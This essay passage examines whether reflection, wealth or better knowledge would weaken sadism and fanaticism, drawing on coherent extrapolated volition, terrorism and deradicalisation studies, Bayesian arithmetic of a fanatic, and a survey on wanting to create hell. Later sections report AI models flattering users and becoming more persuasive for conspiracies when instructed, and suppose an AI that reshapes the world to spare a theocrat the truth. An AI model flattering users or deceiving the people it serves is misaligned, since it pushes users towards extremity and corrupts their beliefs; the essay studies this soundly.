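Unlike Caligula, real sadists usually want something else that conflicts with their cruelty. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus notes that some malevolent people would get rid of their urges if they could, while others approve of them on reflection and regard empathy as a weakness. He doesn't know how many are in each group.

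Suppose two prison guards both enjoy frightening inmates. One is disgusted with himself for it, while the other is annoyed that he sometimes feels sorry for them. If better reasoning made each more like the person he wants to be, the first would lose his cruelty, but the second would lose his pity and could become more dangerous.

Whether the second guard's values would survive honest scrutiny depends on who does the scrutinising. According to Korsgaard, Hume held that a way of judging deserves our trust if it gives a favourable verdict when applied to itself. Hume thought that our moral sense passes this test, because it comes from sympathy and a sympathetic person approves of sympathy. But a moral sense that approved of malice could presumably pass too, since malicious people can approve of malice.

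Hume also thought that morality should satisfy our self-interest. If sadists feel worse after hurting people, as Chester's participants did, their values might fail that part of the test.

Some careful thinkers have approved of pleasure at other people's suffering. Althaus quotes the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who wrote that "the sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever." Edwards thought the damned deserved their punishment, so he was not a sadist in the ordinary sense. If he had stopped believing in hell, or in deserved suffering, he would have had no reason to look forward to the sight. The same may be true of many fanatics, whose cruelty depends on beliefs about their enemies.

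### Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want

The difference between the two guards matters for plans that rely on idealised preferences, meaning what people would want after learning more and reflecting well. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. He suggested that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI should then act on those wishes where they agree, rather than simply obey people's present ones.

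Making people more like who they wish to be would free the first guard from his cruelty but might strengthen the second guard's. Growing up further together could help the second guard if living among kinder people changed what he admired. Even if he never changed, Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection, because the AI would also consider the wishes of his victims, who would not agree to his plans. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement among people to refrain from an action than to take it.

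This protection depends on whose wishes count. If a dictator had an AI idealise only his own preferences, nobody else's objections would restrain the AI. Victims whose wishes nobody counted, such as animals, would also have no protection. And if most people, after reflecting, still wanted some group to suffer, perhaps because they thought the group deserved it, their agreement could make the outcome worse. Karnofsky told the interviewer whom Althaus quotes that some people intend to do nasty things and would still intend to "even if they knew more".

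### Which process of reflection?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values" that there are many ways to idealise a person's preferences, that they can give different results, and that it may be impossible to say which result is right. For example, a man might enjoy cruelty but feel some shame about it. If we resolve the conflict by dropping his weaker feeling, he may lose the shame. If we show him his victims' lives in great detail, he may begin to pity them or enjoy their pain more. If we work out what he would want after a loving childhood, he may turn out gentle, but he could fairly object that we had replaced him with someone else.

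We could choose the process that makes him kindest. That may be a good choice, but our values would then have decided the outcome, and we couldn't claim to have discovered that he was kind underneath. We could instead let him choose, but a man who despises empathy would probably choose a process that did not increase it.

Carlsmith returned to the problem in "An even deeper atheism", which discusses Yudkowsky's view that a worthwhile future must be guided by human values. In a passage that Althaus quotes, Carlsmith asks whether people's values differ so much that they would not fully converge even "on reflection", and offers Stalin as a possible example of someone who would steer the future badly.

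### How likely is moral agreement?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most people with power would probably not converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even in fairly good conditions. If moral realism is true, the correct view could strike most people as very strange. If believing it would automatically motivate them, they might avoid learning it to protect their interests. If believing it wouldn't motivate them, they could learn it and ignore it, as many people now think they ought to give more to charity but don't. A sadist would have a particularly strong reason to avoid any moral truth that would stop him from enjoying cruelty.

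If there are no independent moral truths, people could agree only if they each happened to reach the same conclusions through reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely because reflection involves so many choices. Two people who both want as much happiness as possible may still disagree about which experiences are happiest. They may also differ in how far they trust their first intuitions and how much they are willing to change.

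People agree a good deal today, but those who seem to share the same values could end up with very different ones if they had far more time to think and technology that could change their minds and bodies. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have hardly left their starting point. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

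Some of today's moral agreement also comes from social pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Perhaps many people reject cruelty partly because they would lose friends or their freedom if they didn't, and would reject it less reliably without those penalties. But the Mormon example also shows that people can come to sincerely support a rule they first followed under pressure.

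Progress against cruelty has often depended on victims who could protest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that chickens can't organise a strike, and that people may one day design digital minds that never complain. A sadist who wanted to avoid opposition could choose such victims, though he would presumably want ones that still suffered.

Still, their argument is less discouraging about sadism than about morality in general. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create one of the best possible futures, which they think is a very narrow target. People need much less agreement to rule out torture for fun. A devout Christian and an atheist who cares only about happiness may want completely different futures and still both reject such torture.

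The best case for moral convergence starts from the fact that many moral disputes rest on factual errors or on mistakes that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help find such errors. This would not help with a Caligula who reasoned perfectly, because he would have no such errors left to correct.

For Caligula to change, something else would have to draw different minds towards the same values. Experience itself might teach us what is good and bad, so that anyone who feels agony learns that it is bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident in it. Caligula already knows that agony is bad for the person who feels it, which is why he inflicts it. If he could feel his victims' pain exactly as they do, he might see that it was bad whoever felt it. Or he might stop only because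 the pain hurt him, and start again once he no longer felt it.

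## Does comfort soften fanaticism?

Caligula wants suffering for its own sake, whereas a fanatic usually wants something like a holy land or a pure nation and hurts the people he thinks are in the way. He may have taken up the cause because he was frightened, confused or humiliated. If so, a better life might weaken his commitment to it, even if nobody refuted his beliefs. Whether abundance would give him that better life depends on what he was missing.

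### What a fanatic might be missing

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart thought security mattered most. People who grow up worried about food or violence tend to want strong leaders, strict rules and loyalty to the group, while those who grow up taking survival for granted tend to be more tolerant of outsiders and unusual ways of life. Because Inglehart thought values form mainly in youth, he expected societies to become more tolerant slowly, as secure generations replaced insecure ones.

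The social psychologist Michael Hogg stresses the role of uncertainty about oneself. People who are unsure who they are or how they should behave can find relief in belonging to a group, especially one with sharp boundaries and clear rules, as extremist groups have. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski thinks extremists are often looking for personal significance. A man who has been humiliated, or who feels that his life counts for nothing, may join a cause that promises to make him a hero.

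Suppose machines replace a harbour pilot who has guided ships for thirty years, and the government gives him a good income for life. Inglehart's theory gives no reason to expect him to become less tolerant, since his survival is not in doubt. On Hogg's theory, the outcome depends on whether he still knows who he is without the job. Kruglanski's theory is the most worrying, because the pilot may feel that nobody needs him, and a larger income would do little to change that. A movement could make him feel needed again by telling him that foreigners had ruined his country and that only men like him could save it.

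Nobody can yet test these predictions on a whole society, but researchers have studied both militants who were better off than their neighbours and programmes that gave people money or a new purpose.

### Militants who were not poor

If poverty caused fanaticism, militants should be poorer than the people around them. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 dead Hezbollah fighters with about 120,000 Lebanese of similar age. Of the fighters, 28 per cent counted as poor, against 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had reached at least secondary school, against 38 per cent. The difference in poverty could easily be chance, because the paper had poverty data for only 50 fighters. Most of the fighters were also not terrorists in the usual sense. More died attacking military posts than in any other way, and only three died in suicide bombings.

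Other groups show a similar pattern. The economist Claude Berrebi found that Palestinian suicide bombers were less likely than other Palestinians to come from poor families and more likely to have finished school. Krueger and Malečková also list 27 people closely involved in the Jewish Underground, whose attacks killed 23 Palestinians in the early 1980s. The 27 included teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot.

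These figures describe the people militant groups accepted, who may differ from the people who volunteered. A Hamas leader told the relief worker Nasra Hassan that his group had to choose from "hordes of young men". Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 poor men volunteer, and 500 of 10,000 well-off men do. If the group prefers educated recruits and accepts 20 poor volunteers and 50 well-off ones, most of its recruits will be well off, even though poor men were twice as likely to volunteer.

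Opinion polls avoid this problem because militant groups don't choose who answers them. In December 2001, 87 per cent of Palestinian merchants, farmers and professionals supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 74 per cent of the unemployed. Supporting an attack is very different from carrying one out, but the poll provides no evidence that poorer people were more likely to support attacks.

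Education does not protect people either. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were far more common among Islamist militants from Muslim countries than among the general population. They attribute this partly to frustrated ambition, since many of these countries trained engineers for prestigious careers and then could not provide them. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, was an exception to this pattern. This fits Kruglanski's theory, because an underemployed engineer may have enough to eat and still feel unneeded in his country.

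Gambetta and Hertog also suspect that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers, which is closer to Hogg's theory. START, a terrorism research centre in Maryland, reports that among detained members of the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah in the Philippines, those who unconsciously associated Islam with violence supported terrorism more and had a stronger need for firm answers. But it is unclear whether people become extremists because they dislike ambiguity or learn to dislike it from other extremists.

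None of this refutes Inglehart, because a person can be well off without being secure. A Palestinian doctor in 2001 had a good income by local standards but lived amid shootings, curfews and checkpoints. Krueger and Malečková found that poor countries produced somewhat more international terrorists than rich ones, but that the difference disappeared once they accounted for civil liberties. If political freedom is what matters, growth under a dictator might not reduce terrorism.

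### Who pays for militancy in Pakistan

Poor people may dislike militants because they suffer most from the violence. In *Poverty and Support for Militant Politics*, Blair, Fair and colleagues surveyed 6,000 Pakistanis in 2009. Asking directly about militant groups would have been dangerous in some areas, so the researchers asked about four policies, including a vaccination plan and a change to the school curriculum. They told some respondents that a militant group supported a policy. If those respondents liked the policy less than the others did, they presumably disliked the group.

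Mentioning a militant group lowered support among poor people by about 2 percentage points and made almost no difference among middle-income people. Dislike of militant groups was strongest among the urban poor. It was nearly three times as strong in districts that had seen violence as in peaceful ones.

Blair and colleagues suggest an explanation. Militants often attack the crowded markets of old cities, where poor people sell goods and shop, while richer families live in newer suburbs and can send servants to the shops. The differences in the survey are small, and the researchers did not test this explanation directly. But if it is right, comfort can protect people from the violence they support. In a very rich society, everyone might be able to hold fanatical opinions at little risk to themselves.

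Feeling poor may also have a different effect from being poor. *Relative Poverty, Perceived Violence, and Support for Militant Politics* (Fair, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a later study in Pakistan, tried to separate the two. According to a summary by PoliSciData, people who felt poorer than others supported militant groups more, while people who were actually poor supported them less. If so, rivalry over rank, which growth doesn't end, could encourage militancy as well as spite.

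### Cash and training in Kandahar

Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) tested what happens when people's circumstances improve, which surveys cannot show. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* reports their randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar, Afghanistan, whom the Taliban or government forces might have recruited. According to Good Authority's *To win hearts and minds in Afghanistan, some aid programs worked better*, one group received three to six months of vocational training, another received $75 through their mobile phones, a third received both and a fourth received neither.

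Lyall and colleagues found that training improved livelihoods only modestly and hardly changed which side people supported. The cash did not raise incomes. It made people more favourable to the government at first, but this effect soon faded. PoliSciData's *Cash Transfers Boost Taliban Support in Afghanistan Long-Term* reports that support for the Taliban then rose. Perhaps people who had received one payment expected more and felt let down when none came.

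The trial is a good reason to doubt that small gifts win loyalty in a war. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of abundance, because the participants still lived in a war zone and $75 would not have changed anyone's prospects for long. A fair test of Inglehart's theory would need to give people lasting security and probably follow their children too.

### Another way for Tamil Tigers to matter

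A programme in Sri Lanka tested Kruglanski's theory more directly. After defeating the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, in 2009, the government detained thousands of their members and offered them rehabilitation. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017), which Kruglanski co-wrote, examined the results. The McCain Institute describes the programme as a mix of education, job training, and psychological and social support. These were meant to give detainees a way to feel significant without the Tigers.

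The researchers questioned detainees at the start and end of a year. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* says that five questions measured support for violent extremism and eleven measured feelings such as shame and insignificance. Support for extremism fell more among detainees who received the full programme than among those given a minimal version. Detainees who came to feel less insignificant also tended to become less extreme.

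Webber and colleagues also found that released detainees were less extreme than other people in their communities. This is surprising, since the detainees had belonged to the Tigers, and it may not be true. The government would have been reluctant to release anyone who still seemed extreme, and former detainees had more reason than their neighbours to watch what they said. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critical article from Ilankai Tamil Sangam, notes that participants also reported more goodwill towards the Sri Lankan government. Detainees who wanted to go home had good reason to report goodwill even if they didn't feel it.

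Even if the programme worked, it is hard to tell why. Job training may help because it makes someone feel useful, or because it brings in money. Only the money would be easy to provide in a society where machines did most of the work. People can feel useful without a job, for instance by raising children or running a football club, but they may need help to find such roles. Some will also want to matter on a much larger scale.

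### Why payment can backfire

Governments could also try to buy fanatics off, but this may fail if the cause involves a sacred value, one its holder refuses to trade for money or other goods. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested such offers on 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Islamic Jihad.

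The researchers first separated people who merely opposed a concession from those who ruled it out however much their people might gain, whom they called moral absolutists. Among the settlers, 46 per cent refused ever to give up part of the Land of Israel, and 54 per cent of the students ruled out any concession on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. About 80 per cent of the refugees were moral absolutists.

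Everyone then considered an imaginary peace deal. In one version for students, Palestinians would get their own state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A third of the students, chosen at random, heard only this. Another third heard that Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The rest heard that Israel would instead formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

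Money made people who were not absolutists less hostile to the deals, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry and less supportive of violence. Among refugees, such a concession roughly halved the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. For example, if 40 per cent would otherwise have felt joy, about 26 per cent would feel it after the concession. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters.

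Payment seems to backfire because it implies that a sacred thing is for sale. If a stranger offers a mother money for her child, doubling the offer won't make her less angry. A symbolic concession, in which the other side gives up something sacred of its own, doesn't put a price on anything. Ginges and colleagues found that such concessions did not make people more confident that peace would last, so participants were probably not just responding to a better deal.

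The deals were hypothetical, though, and angry answers to an interviewer do not show that anyone would have turned violent. Some of the sums were also small. One version of the deal presented to settlers offered Israel $1 billion a year, about $140 per Israeli. An offer of that size could not disprove earlier researchers' suspicion that many "sacred" values have a price if it is high enough.

But some versions offered something closer to abundance. Settlers heard that they could live in peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, and refugees heard a similar promise. Absolutists reacted badly to these offers too.

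Still, offering people comfort in exchange for giving up Jerusalem is very different from offering it without conditions. People could benefit from cheaper medicine or safer streets without renouncing a cause. The experiments are therefore evidence against bribing fanatics, but they don't show that people who grow up rich and safe will be just as fanatical. A government could easily attach conditions to comfort, for example by paying a basic income only to people who swore loyalty to it.

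Abundance might also help by changing the minds of people who are not absolutists. Ginges and Atran note that usually only a small part of a population commits violence for a sacred cause. That part may depend on the votes, money or silence of many others. In the 2006 Palestinian election, Hamas won 57 per cent of the seats with 44 per cent of the popular vote, against 41 per cent for its main rival. If greater comfort had persuaded a few voters in every hundred to choose differently, the result might have changed even if the absolutists had not.

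Sacred values need not be religious, so a decline in religion might not reduce them. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes the anthropologist Scott Atran, who says that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear technology, which had no religious meaning at first.

### Why fanatics need their sacred values

Most people with sacred values never hurt anyone for them. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas (2019) gives the examples of Pope Francis and a Buddhist sage, who may be as committed to their ideals as any terrorist. He argues that fanatics differ from them in how they depend on their values: they need at least one sacred value to hold their identity together, think that the value loses its standing if other people reject it, and identify with a group that shares it.

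These features reinforce one another. If a man's sense of who he is depends on his faith, and he thinks unbelief degrades that faith, an unbeliever threatens him just by existing. Argument seems pointless to him because his faith never rested on argument, so he comes to see the unbeliever as an enemy to defeat. Katsafanas contrasts such a man with the Amish, who keep strict rules but don't need the rest of America's approval.

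A fanatic's particular beliefs may matter less than his need to believe something without question. Katsafanas describes an American neo-Nazi who converted to a violent form of Islam and, by his own confession, killed his two neo-Nazi roommates in 2017.

On this account, money would do little for a fanatic directly, since it doesn't give anyone a sense of who he is. Katsafanas mentions teenagers in rich democracies who identify with ISIS or try to join it. Comfort could still help some people indirectly. A woman with time for friends, music and her grandchildren has several things to build her life on, and she can lose one without losing her sense of who she is. Abundance could be dangerous for someone whose only firm identity was his job, if it took that job away.

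Katsafanas offers a philosophical analysis, and he chose its conditions to fit people we already call fanatics. He doesn't claim to have measured how many people have fragile identities or whether comfort would strengthen those identities. But his account helps explain why Kruglanski and Hogg could both be right, since the same movement can give a person a sense of who he is and why he matters.

### The years before security arrives

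Even if lasting security makes people more tolerant, the changes that lead to it might make them less tolerant. The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in 1970 that people turn to political violence when they get less than they think they deserve. Of two men who each live on 30,000 a year, one may never have earned more, while the other earned 60,000 until last spring and expected a promotion. Only the second man has lost the future he was counting on, and he may want someone to blame.

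Germany had a wave of attacks on foreigners in the early 1990s, soon after communism collapsed in the east. Krueger and Malečková describe a study of 543 German counties in which unemployment did not predict the violence once the researchers allowed for the difference between east and west. In the former East Germany, the violence was worst in the counties furthest from the west. The researchers blamed this on weak policing and on hatred that the communist government had suppressed. The upheaval may therefore have released existing hostility without creating much more.

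Sudden hardship alone doesn't seem to be enough to increase hate crimes. Lynchings of black Americans did not increase during the Great Depression, even though incomes fell sharply. Krueger and Malečková conclude that hate crimes have more to do with official encouragement and failing law enforcement than with the economy. This suggests that a society going through rapid change should pay attention to its courts and police as well as to unemployment.

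Transformative AI could make a country rich and still leave many people worse off for a time, because they might lose their jobs before they received a share of the new wealth. Paying them before their jobs disappeared would reduce their fear of losing income. It would do less for those who mainly missed being useful, and they might still miss it after everyone was secure.

A short crisis could also have lasting effects. If Inglehart is right that values form in youth, a girl who is fifteen during a ten-year upheaval may still hold the values she learned then when she is seventy. A movement founded in those years might outlive its founders, because by the time everyone was comfortable it would have a sacred cause to pass on and members' deaths to avenge.

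## Would knowledge and reflection free fanatics from their convictions or harden them?

A movement that outlives the hardship that produced it still has to keep people believing. Fanaticism, unlike Caligula's cruelty, usually involves a mistaken belief, so greater intelligence and better information might free a fanatic from his convictions. That depends on whether he wants the information and how he uses it.

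David Althaus expects this to matter more in a rich world. People now often argue about means, such as how to create jobs or make things more affordable. If abundance settled those arguments, a larger share of the remaining ones would be about ends, and fanatics may refuse to change their ends or compromise on them.

### A theocrat with an obedient AI

Althaus and several co-authors make the pessimistic case in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They doubt that an AI would be safe in a fanatic's hands even if it followed his idealised preferences, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, instead of his present ones. They think many fanatics want most of all to be proved right, and some try to change the world when it contradicts their beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come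 true. A religious fanatic may also deny that learning more should change his beliefs, because he thinks nobody can improve on God's word. He may wish to be more devout and less troubled by doubt, but not better informed.

Althaus and his co-authors ask readers to imagine that in 2040 the leader of a theocratic state gains control of a superintelligent AI. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people, and nothing in his life suggests that he cares much about truth. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were mostly right. They suggest that an AI acting in his interests might spare him the misery of learning this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

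The example seems to confuse what the theocrat wants now with what he would want if he knew more. He dreads the truth before he has learned it, but a patient may also dread a diagnosis and still want treatment once she has heard it. If the theocrat tortures prisoners only because he thinks God commands it, he would have no reason to continue once he knew that God does not. The AI could work out what he would want and release the prisoners without putting him through the discovery. Concern for his feelings might justify breaking the news gently, or perhaps lying to him, but not keeping real people in cells.

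More knowledge may still fail to change some fanatics. Someone who spends forty years punishing heretics because he thinks God wants it may come to hate them whatever God wants, and better theology would not remove that hatred. Somebody must also decide what counts as knowing more. If an AI trying to work out what a theocrat would want if he knew more accepts his view that scripture is the highest form of knowledge, it will work out what he would want after learning more scripture.

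The designers could insist on a more neutral way of learning. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some fanatics might even agree to it if told that more knowledge could only vindicate correct beliefs. A confident believer might find that hard to refuse, but he could stop as soon as the answers began to contradict his beliefs, unless he had committed in advance to continuing.

Knowledge and reflection don't help if the AI simply does what a fanatic says. Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists careful enough to build a safe superintelligent AI might also be humble enough to make it consider everyone's wishes. Althaus and his co-authors reply that fanatics could steal the technology without acquiring the humility. Nazi Germany built rockets and Stalin's Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming wiser.

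### A hundred pieces of contrary evidence

Even a fanatic who weighs evidence correctly may hardly change his mind. Suppose a man believes, at odds of 99,999 to 1, that his movement is right, and also that its enemies constantly fabricate evidence. He therefore expects any given report to contradict the movement with probability 0.9 if the movement is right and 0.95 if it is wrong.

Each contrary report multiplies his odds that the movement is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947. After 100 independent contrary reports, his odds are 99,999 × (0.9 ÷ 0.95)¹⁰⁰, which is still about 450 to 1. His confidence has fallen from 99.999 per cent to 99.8 per cent. He would need 213 such reports before he thought the movement more likely wrong than right.

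His arithmetic is correct. A newcomer who shared his view of the enemy but started at even odds would put the odds at about 223 to 1 *against* the movement after the same 100 reports. Cognitive enhancement would help both calculate faster, but they would still disagree.

The result depends heavily on how much fabrication the believer expects. In every row of the table, he starts with odds of 99,999 to 1 that the movement is right, and he gives contrary reports a probability of 0.95 if it is wrong.

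| Chance of a contrary report if the movement is right | Odds after 100 contrary reports | Reports needed to lose the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Almost certain it is wrong | 6 |
| 0.50 | Almost certain it is wrong | 18 |
| 0.90 | About 450 to 1 in favour | 213 |
| 0.95 | 99,999 to 1 in favour | No number is enough |
| 0.99 | About 6 million to 1 in favour | No number is enough |

The man in the last row becomes surer when he meets contrary evidence, because he thinks enemies would attack the truth even more fiercely than a falsehood. To be consistent, he must also become less sure when a report doesn't contradict the movement. Such a report has a probability of 0.01 if the movement is right and 0.05 if it is wrong, so a single one should cut his odds that the movement is right to a fifth of what they were. A fanatic who takes attacks as proof that he is right, and silence as proof that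 his critics have given up, is making a mistake that better reasoning could correct.

The same rule makes things worse for the man in the third row. Even if his movement is wrong, about 5 reports in 100 will fail to contradict it, and each of those doubles his odds that it is right (0.1 ÷ 0.05). After 95 contrary reports and 5 others, his odds are still about 19,000 to 1. If he thinks a single ministry of lies writes all the reports, he won't treat them as independent. He will count 100 contrary reports as one, and his odds will fall only to about 95,000 to 1.

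More information of the same sort will therefore do little to change his mind, but information about where the reports come from could change it a lot. If his enemies really fabricate all the contrary evidence, any ten hostile documents he checks himself should be fake. If he visits the archive and finds ten genuine ones, he has reason to expect less fabrication, and he may move from the third row to the second. After that, 18 more reports might be enough. A movement that forbids its members to visit the archive prevents them from testing the assumption that their other beliefs depend on.

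The arithmetic also makes a fanatic who admits some doubt less reassuring. Althaus and his co-authors describe a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" of this kind. He can change his mind in principle, but he might die, or win a war, before he had seen enough evidence to do so.

### Do better reasoners think more fairly about politics?

Real people don't calculate odds like this, and clever people may use their abilities to defend what they already believe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested this with a puzzle in a paper first circulated in 2013. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, and in 45 of 50 cities that did not. The cities without a ban did better, because crime fell in 90 per cent of them and in 75 per cent of the cities with one. Someone who compared only 150 with 45 might think the ban worked.

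Some participants saw a table like this about handguns, and others saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version. On the handgun version, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. He argued that people accept a first impression they like and do the harder calculation only when they dislike it.

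If this were generally true, raising everyone's intelligence might make political hatred worse. But later studies have not supported it well. In a preregistered replication reported in 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues did not find the effect. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans.

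Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook also proposed another explanation for the original pattern. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about guns, as well as in which side they want to win. People can reasonably doubt a study because it contradicts everything else they have heard, as a physicist would doubt a report of a perpetual motion machine. In three studies, the researchers separated people's earlier factual beliefs from their political loyalties. Loyalty affected how people judged evidence, but it affected good and bad reasoners about equally. Better reasoners seemed to rely more on their earlier beliefs.

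This is good news about most people, since it suggests that they don't usually use their intelligence to deceive themselves. It is less encouraging about fanatics, because relying on earlier beliefs is what kept the man in the example at 450 to 1. These studies also tested ordinary Americans on ordinary political questions, so they don't show how a brilliant member of a violent sect would treat evidence against it.

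A fanatic's willingness to change course may matter more than his general ability. In 2019, Leor Zmigrod and colleagues tested about 1,000 people in Britain and the United States for mental rigidity. In one task, people sorted cards by a rule they had to discover, such as matching colours. The rule then changed without warning, and rigid people kept using the old one. Those who adapted poorly on such tests were more likely to endorse violence for their country and to say they would die for it.

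Rigidity could be a cause or a result of extremism, as with militants' need for firm answers. The study can't show which, because it tested everyone's flexibility and attitudes at about the same time. Saying that one would die for one's country is also very different from joining a militia. But if rigidity does contribute to extremism, an enhancement that made people more flexible might help more than one that made them better at mathematics, though a fanatic would probably see such a treatment as an attack on his faith.

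Many people who aren't fanatics also don't think evidence should decide everything. Althaus and his co-authors cite research by Pennycook in which about a fifth of people in Western societies scored below the midpoint on a questionnaire about taking contrary evidence into account. They also report that over 90 per cent of people in Pakistan, and more than half in Iran, told the World Values Survey that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. Such answers may express loyalty more than a method of reasoning. Someone who gives them may still take antibiotics and change his mind about a neighbour, but he has said he doesn't intend to let science overrule him on questions he holds sacred.

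### Arguing with a patient machine

One way to change a committed believer's mind is to answer his own reasons for the belief. Few people have the knowledge or patience to do this, but an AI might. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round written conversation. People's confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. Confidence changed little in a comparison group that chatted with the model about something else.

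The conversations also worked on people who said the theory was important to their worldview. The updating example suggests that this is because someone who distrusts officials gives little weight to a general denial from them, but can check a detailed answer about how steel behaves in a fire.

This was an early result, and it concerned beliefs that people can usually give up without losing their family or income, such as the belief that the moon landings were fake. The volunteers had also agreed to talk to the machine. A fall of a fifth takes someone from 80 per cent confident to 64 per cent, so most of the participants still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

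Later experiments narrowed down what had changed people's minds. In 2025 Costello and his colleagues varied the model's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without facts. The same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. These results favour the hopeful view that many false beliefs persist because nobody has given the believer a good answer.

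But the same technology can argue for falsehoods. In experiments that Costello and his colleagues released in early 2026, people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. People also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. So truth has some advantage, but whoever writes the model's instructions can remove it.

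An AI may strengthen a belief without anyone telling it to. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one, which teaches models to flatter. In a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and colleagues, people who discussed political issues with flattering chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those whose chatbots disagreed with them became more moderate. People enjoyed the flattering chatbots more. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who received flattering advice about personal quarrels became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up.

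The flattery experiments worry pessimists of Althaus's kind because, if people can choose their own AI, those who most need to be challenged may be the least likely to choose one that challenges them. The essay on fanaticism describes an extreme case, which it calls no more than conceivable. A superintelligent AI built to please a religious fanatic might make his scriptures literally true, including the parts about hell, so that he never had to learn they were false.

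Flattery from an AI does put anyone who wants power at a disadvantage. Althaus and his co-authors argue that a regime whose AI must repeat its doctrine may lose ground to rivals whose AI is designed to find the truth. They blame the failure of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme partly on its rejection of "Jewish physics". But past regimes have often allowed honest thinking where they needed it and forbidden it elsewhere. A theocrat could similarly give his engineers an AI that is accurate about metal fatigue while using a more flattering one himself.

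### Who would want to create hell?

Some of the most dangerous convictions may contain no factual error for an AI to correct. Someone could know everything about the lives of evil people and still think they deserve to suffer without end. This retributivism matters for the future because advanced technology might make endless punishment possible.

To find out how common the attitude is, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. One statement in the survey began, "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", and went on to describe punishing evil people with extreme suffering forever. Another was that the respondent would, if able, create a system to make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. In a third item, the researchers asked respondents whether they wanted such a system.

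The researchers kept only the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves. For instance, they excluded anyone whose estimates of the percentage of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the percentage who deserve endless unbearable pain added up to more than 110.

They then counted people as "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked separately how long the punishment should last, and said at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it.

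| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Wants a system of eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create one personally | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't be the whole explanation, because Althaus puts the consistent share at about 16 to 19 per cent in China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent in the United States.

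Careless clicking is a worry, since the researchers had to discard almost two thirds of the answers. A reader of the survey's supplementary tables thought it absurd that a quarter of Chinese respondents would condemn at least 58 per cent of humanity to eternal pain. Althaus replied that this figure came from the unfiltered sample. After filtering, it fell to 10 per cent, though some careless answers probably remain.

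They are unlikely to account for the main result, though. Someone answering at random would agree with the hell statement about three times in seven and choose "Forever", one of eleven options, once in eleven. So even if everyone answered at random, no more than about 4 per cent would count as consistent and concerning. The definition is less effective at excluding people who agree with whatever they read and always pick the most extreme option, although the attention checks should have caught some of them.

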